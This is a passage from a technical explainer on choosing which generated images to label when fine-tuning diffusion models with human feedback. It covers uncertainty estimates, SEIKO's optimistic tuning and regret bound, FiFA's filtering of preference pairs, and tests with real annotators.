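The sum runs over the labelled images, and the regularisation $\lambda$ keeps the estimate finite when there are few labels. Suppose the features record only whether a picture is ordinary, $(1, 0)$, or garish, $(0, 1)$. For a kind with $n$ labelled images, the formula reduces to $1/\sqrt{n + \lambda}$. The table uses $\lambda = 1$.

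| Labelled images | Uncertainty, ordinary | Uncertainty, garish |
|---|---|---|
| 99 ordinary, 1 garish | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Eight more ordinary | 0.096 | 0.71 |
| Eight more garish | 0.10 | 0.32 |

Labeling eight garish pictures lowers the uncertainty by 0.39, while labeling eight ordinary ones lowers it by only 0.004. The formula doesn't include the ratings, so a team can choose a whole batch in advance, updating $\Sigma$ after each pick as if the label had already arrived.

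For preference pairs, the difference between the two images' features replaces $\phi(x)$. With these crude features, that difference is zero for two ordinary pictures, so only a mixed pair has any uncertainty to reduce.

### SEIKO

The most developed version of this idea for diffusion models is SEIKO, from Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*. SEIKO doesn't pick images from a pool. It trains the generator itself to produce images that either score well or would be informative to label. One round has four steps:

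1. The current generator makes a batch of images.
2. The team obtains a rating for each image and adds it to all the earlier ratings.
3. It refits the scorer $r_i$ and the uncertainty estimate $u_i$ to the enlarged dataset.
4. It tunes the generator on $r_i + u_i$, without new ratings, under two KL penalties.

With $p_0$ for the pretrained generator and $p_{i-1}$ for the one from the previous round, the fourth step maximises

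$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\big[r_i(x) + u_i(x)\big] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{i-1})$$

and the exact solution is

$$p_i(x) \propto p_0(x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\; p_{i-1}(x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{r_i(x) + u_i(x)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

The penalty with coefficient $\beta$ keeps each round's change small. The penalty with coefficient $\alpha$ ties every round to the pretrained generator. Even if $\alpha$ is small, an image that the pretrained generator can't make has probability zero in every round.

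In the proof of SEIKO's guarantee, $\beta$ grows with the rounds and equals $(i-1)\alpha$ in round $i$. Substituting one round's solution into the next gives

$$p_i(x) \propto p_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{1}{i}\sum_{j=1}^{i}\big[r_j(x) + u_j(x)\big]\right)$$

So the generator in round $i$ is optimal for the average of all the optimistic scores so far, with a single penalty of fixed strength $\alpha$. With GARDO's moving reference, the penalty weakens over the rounds.

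The guarantee concerns regret, which is how far SEIKO's generators fall short of some rival. Let $v$ be the true value of an image and let $J(p) = \mathbb{E}_p[v] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_0)$. With high probability, for any rival $p'$ and $K$ rounds,

$$J(p') - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} J(p_i) \;\le\; \frac{2}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_i}\big[u_i(x)\big]$$

The argument assumes that $u_i$ bounds the scorer's error. Then $r_i + u_i$ is never below an image's true value and never more than $2u_i$ above it, so the rival's true value is at most its optimistic score. SEIKO's generator maximises the optimistic score under the penalties, and the schedule for $\beta$ makes the leftover penalty terms cancel across rounds. The only remaining term is the amount by which the optimistic score can exceed the true value of the generator's own images.

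The bound for pessimistic tuning depends on the uncertainty about the rival's images, which stays large if the dataset doesn't cover them. SEIKO's bound depends instead on the uncertainty about its own images, which are rated in the next round. The generator therefore makes either good images or images whose ratings reduce the uncertainty.

For a linear scorer with $d$ features and one rating per round, the bound after $K$ ratings is proportional to $d/\sqrt{K}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving it takes four times as many ratings. With 768 features, the size of one common CLIP embedding, and 15,360 ratings, $d/\sqrt{K}$ is about 6. True values lie between 0 and 1 in the theory, so a bound of that size is uninformative, although far fewer features may matter.

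The guarantee also relies on the same demanding assumptions as pessimistic tuning about the error bound, the scorer and ratings of single images. In addition, it requires tuning to reach the exact solution in every round. Even then, it applies to the average over all rounds, not to the last generator, which is the one a developer would want to use.

### What the image experiment measured

Uehara and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts naming 50 animals and tested it on six others, including "snail" and "cheetah". Their method, SEIKO, used 1,024 ratings in the first round, then 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, for a total of 15,360.

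All of these ratings came from the LAION Aesthetics Predictor V2, not from people. The predictor is a fixed scorer that others had trained on more than 400,000 human ratings, and it was also used to evaluate the results. The experiment therefore measures how efficiently each method learns and raises the predictor's scores. If the predictor overrates some kind of picture, the method that finds such pictures fastest will rank best.

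| Method | Ratings | Average predictor score |
|---|---|---|
| One batch, then tuning | All on the untuned generator's images | 7.22 |
| Guidance, without tuning | All on the untuned generator's images | 5.78 |
| Policy gradient with a KL penalty | Throughout tuning | 6.13 |
| Greedy rounds | Four rounds, no uncertainty term, $\beta = 0$ | 6.24 |
| SEIKO, linear uncertainty | Four rounds | 8.17 |
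| SEIKO, four resampled scorers | Four rounds | 7.77 |

The greedy method did worse than labelling one large batch at the start, so new ratings in each round were not enough by themselves. SEIKO beat both, but it differs from the greedy method in both the uncertainty term and the KL penalty, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

The published settings suggest that the penalty produced most of the linear version's lead of almost two points over the greedy method. The formula multiplies the linear uncertainty by 0.01 and caps the result at 0.01, while the predictor's scale runs from 1 to 10. With $\beta = 1$, a bonus of at most 0.01 can change the odds between two images by only about 1% per round. If the code follows the formula, the bonus can hardly explain the lead. The version with four resampled scorers uses the highest of their scores and has no such cap, yet it did slightly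 worse.

The team repeated its other experiments ten times but not this one. In one of the repeated experiments, the team designed fluorescent proteins using 2,000 ratings from another fixed network. SEIKO scored 3.84 and 3.87, compared with 3.66 for a single batch and 3.62 for greedy rounds. The methods ranked in the same order as in this experiment, but SEIKO's lead was smaller.

### When to add uncertainty and when to subtract it

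SEIKO adds the uncertainty estimate to the score, whereas pessimistic tuning subtracts it. Which is better depends on whether more labels are coming.

Suppose ordinary pictures score 0, with almost no uncertainty, and the generator can also make a new kind that nobody has rated. Every rating of the new kind equals its true value, which is either −1 or +1. With $\lambda = 1$, the linear scorer's estimate after $n$ ratings is the true value multiplied by $n/(n+1)$, and its uncertainty is $1/\sqrt{n+1}$.

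| Ratings of the new kind | Bad kind, score plus $u$ | Bad kind, score minus $u$ | Good kind, score plus $u$ | Good kind, score minus $u$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 0.21 | −1.21 | 1.21 | −0.21 |
| 2 | −0.09 | −1.24 | 1.24 | 0.09 |
| 8 | −0.56 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0.56 |

An optimistic project gives a new kind of image a high score at first, so the generator starts by making it, whether it is good or bad. Two ratings are enough to find out which. If it is bad, they lower its score below that of ordinary images, and tuning moves the generator away from it; otherwise the score stays high.

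A project that is pessimistic about a new kind of image starts by steering its generator away from it. If the kind is good, two ratings would be enough to rank it above ordinary pictures, but the generator makes so few examples that people don't get to rate them.

A project that can't buy labels stays in the first row. Optimism would fill its output with pictures nobody has checked, and nothing would correct the score if those pictures were bad. Pessimism prevents this, though it may lose some good pictures.

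A team with a limited budget could use both approaches. While labels are still arriving, it would tune generators on the score plus the uncertainty and use them only to produce images for rating. It would then tune the release version on the score minus the uncertainty, using the same data.

Adding uncertainty to the reward makes sense only for epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more labels can reduce. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026), which isn't about images, lowers the reward wherever annotators' ratings vary. That variation remains however many labels there are, so it suits a permanent discount. If it were added to the reward instead, it would keep drawing the generator back to pictures people disagree about.

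### Selecting among labels people have already given

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tackle a different selection problem. Their method, FiFA, picks a small subset of existing preference pairs for Diffusion-DPO. It ranks each pair by

$$\big|r(x^+, c) - r(x^-, c)\big| + 0.5\,q(c) + 0.5\log\|c - c'\|$$

The first term is the preference margin according to PickScore. The second is a language model's rating of the prompt from 0 to 10, with lower ratings for garbled or harmful text. The third is larger when the prompt is far from its neighbour $c'$ among the other prompts, so it favours variety.

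FiFA selected 5,000 of the 850,000 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2. Tuning Stable Diffusion XL on them took 18.3 GPU-hours, compared with 1,760 for the full dataset, and the average PickScore was about the same, 22.76 against 22.73. But when three annotators compared the results for each of 400 prompts, they preferred the FiFA version 54.8% of the time and the full-data version 37.0% of the time. The full-data version was an existing public model with different training settings, so the selection may not explain the whole gap.

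In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 1.5, training on pairs of images with similar PickScores gave the worst results, below training on a random subset. The ablation also used PickScore to evaluate the results, which favours pairs with a large difference in PickScore.

FiFA keeps pairs with a clear preference, while active selection usually looks for unclear ones. The two are compatible because active selection happens before labelling and FiFA's filtering happens after it. Before a pair is labelled, a small predicted margin may mean that the scorer has too little information, which a label could provide. Once the pair is labelled, a single choice between two almost equally good pictures is mostly noise, and training a generator on it does little good.

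Yang and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer large margins. Their linear model assumes that each pair gives a noisy measurement of the score difference, with the same amount of noise for every pair, so the information in a pair grows with $d^2$ without limit. People's choices carry less information than this. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information peaks at a moderate margin and then falls, because almost everyone chooses the same image when the margin is large.

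The margin in the formula is an absolute value, so FiFA also keeps pairs in which PickScore gives a much higher score to the image the person rejected. In some of these pairs the person chose carelessly, and in others PickScore's scores are badly wrong. FiFA makes better use of existing labels, but they all concern old images, and it adds none for the tuned generator's output.

### Tests with real annotators

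Most evidence for active selection comes from simulations in which a known function supplies the labels. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also tested labels from crowd workers on simulated control tasks. With these labels, none of the methods tested learned the workers' preferences well or did better with active selection than with random selection. The labels came from several people with different standards. Their disagreement can look like something the model has yet to learn, so active selection may favour pairs with unreliable labels.

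*CropReward* (Sheng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to images, with real annotators. It used 14 methods to crop each of 1,019 photographs, then paired every crop with the original and with the other crops of the same photograph, making 106,995 pairs. Five vision-language models first voted on each pair. Two people then judged the pair if the vote was unanimous, four if four models agreed or if three agreed and the other two split, and six if the vote was closer. The annotators didn't see the votes, and an extra person reviewed any pair on which they disagreed.

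This rule sets how many people judge each pair. Two people still check every pair on which all five models agree, which saves less labour than skipping those pairs would, but means people can catch a mistake that the models share. The ablations cover the scorer's loss and inputs but not the allocation of annotators, so the benefit over assigning the same number of people to every pair has not been measured.

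The human labels covered images that HPSv3 ranked poorly. On general photographs, HPSv3 picked people's favourite from the 15 candidates 6% of the time, about the rate of random guessing. A scorer trained on the new labels picked the favourite 30% of the time, though unlike HPSv3 it was also given the original photograph.

Other recent methods reduce the number of images generated instead of the number of labels. *SPROUT* (Hu, Mehra and Mussmann, 2026) chooses prompts before generating any images. A small model predicts from each prompt how large an update the resulting images would cause, and prompts with larger predicted updates are more likely to be selected. On GenEval, this method reached the final score of random prompt selection in about 44% as many training iterations.

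SPROUT used only automatic rewards, but a similar prediction could help decide what annotators should judge, since a scorer's errors do more harm on prompts that change the generator more. A large update doesn't show that the scorer is wrong, so the prediction could only supplement a measure of uncertainty.

Selecting images carefully can't help if the generator never makes the informative ones. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 often leaves out the bike when asked for "a dolphin riding a bike". *DiffExp* (Chae, Choi and colleagues, 2025) gets more variety by using very weak guidance in the early denoising steps and giving extra weight to a random word in the prompt. With frozen scorers, this method reached the same scores with about 20% fewer images. It could also give annotators a wider choice, though the generator would seldom make some of those images in normal use.

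### Confident errors and broken images

An uncertainty estimate can be low for images that nobody has rated. Suppose the scorer's features don't distinguish garish pictures from ordinary ones, so both have the feature vector $(1, 0)$. After 99 labels on ordinary pictures, a garish one has an uncertainty of 0.10, even if no annotator has seen one. A picture of a hand with a sixth finger can also get a low estimate for the same reason.

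More labels may not help if the reward model is too simple. In a simulated robot task, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) compared a flexible reward model with a linear one under the same active querying. The flexible model kept improving, while the linear one got stuck with more than 10% of its preferences wrong because it couldn't represent the true reward.

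One safeguard is to include some random pairs among those people judge. If 1% of the generator's pictures are garish, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 200 random pairs will match a garish picture with an ordinary one. Another safeguard is to label some of the highest-scoring images regardless of uncertainty, since tuning makes those more common. SEIKO comes close to this by obtaining ratings for every image in its batch, including those with high scores and low uncertainty.

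The opposite failure is to use too many labels on broken images. Static, smeared faces and half-formed objects are unlike anything in the rated set, so their uncertainty is high. If 20 of 1,000 candidates are broken in a way nobody has rated, and the team labels the 50 with the highest uncertainty, the broken ones may take up 40% of the labels. Recalculating the uncertainty after each pick limits this waste. In the linear example, picking eight broken images reduces their uncertainty from 1 to 0.33, and other kinds of picture then move up the list.

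SEIKO penalizes the tuned generator for moving away from the pretrained one, which keeps it from producing pure static but not from repeating faults the pretrained generator already has. Some labels on pictures with these faults are useful, because a scorer has to learn to give such pictures low scores. It learns this from comparisons between faulty pictures and sound ones, and learns very little from comparisons between two faulty ones.
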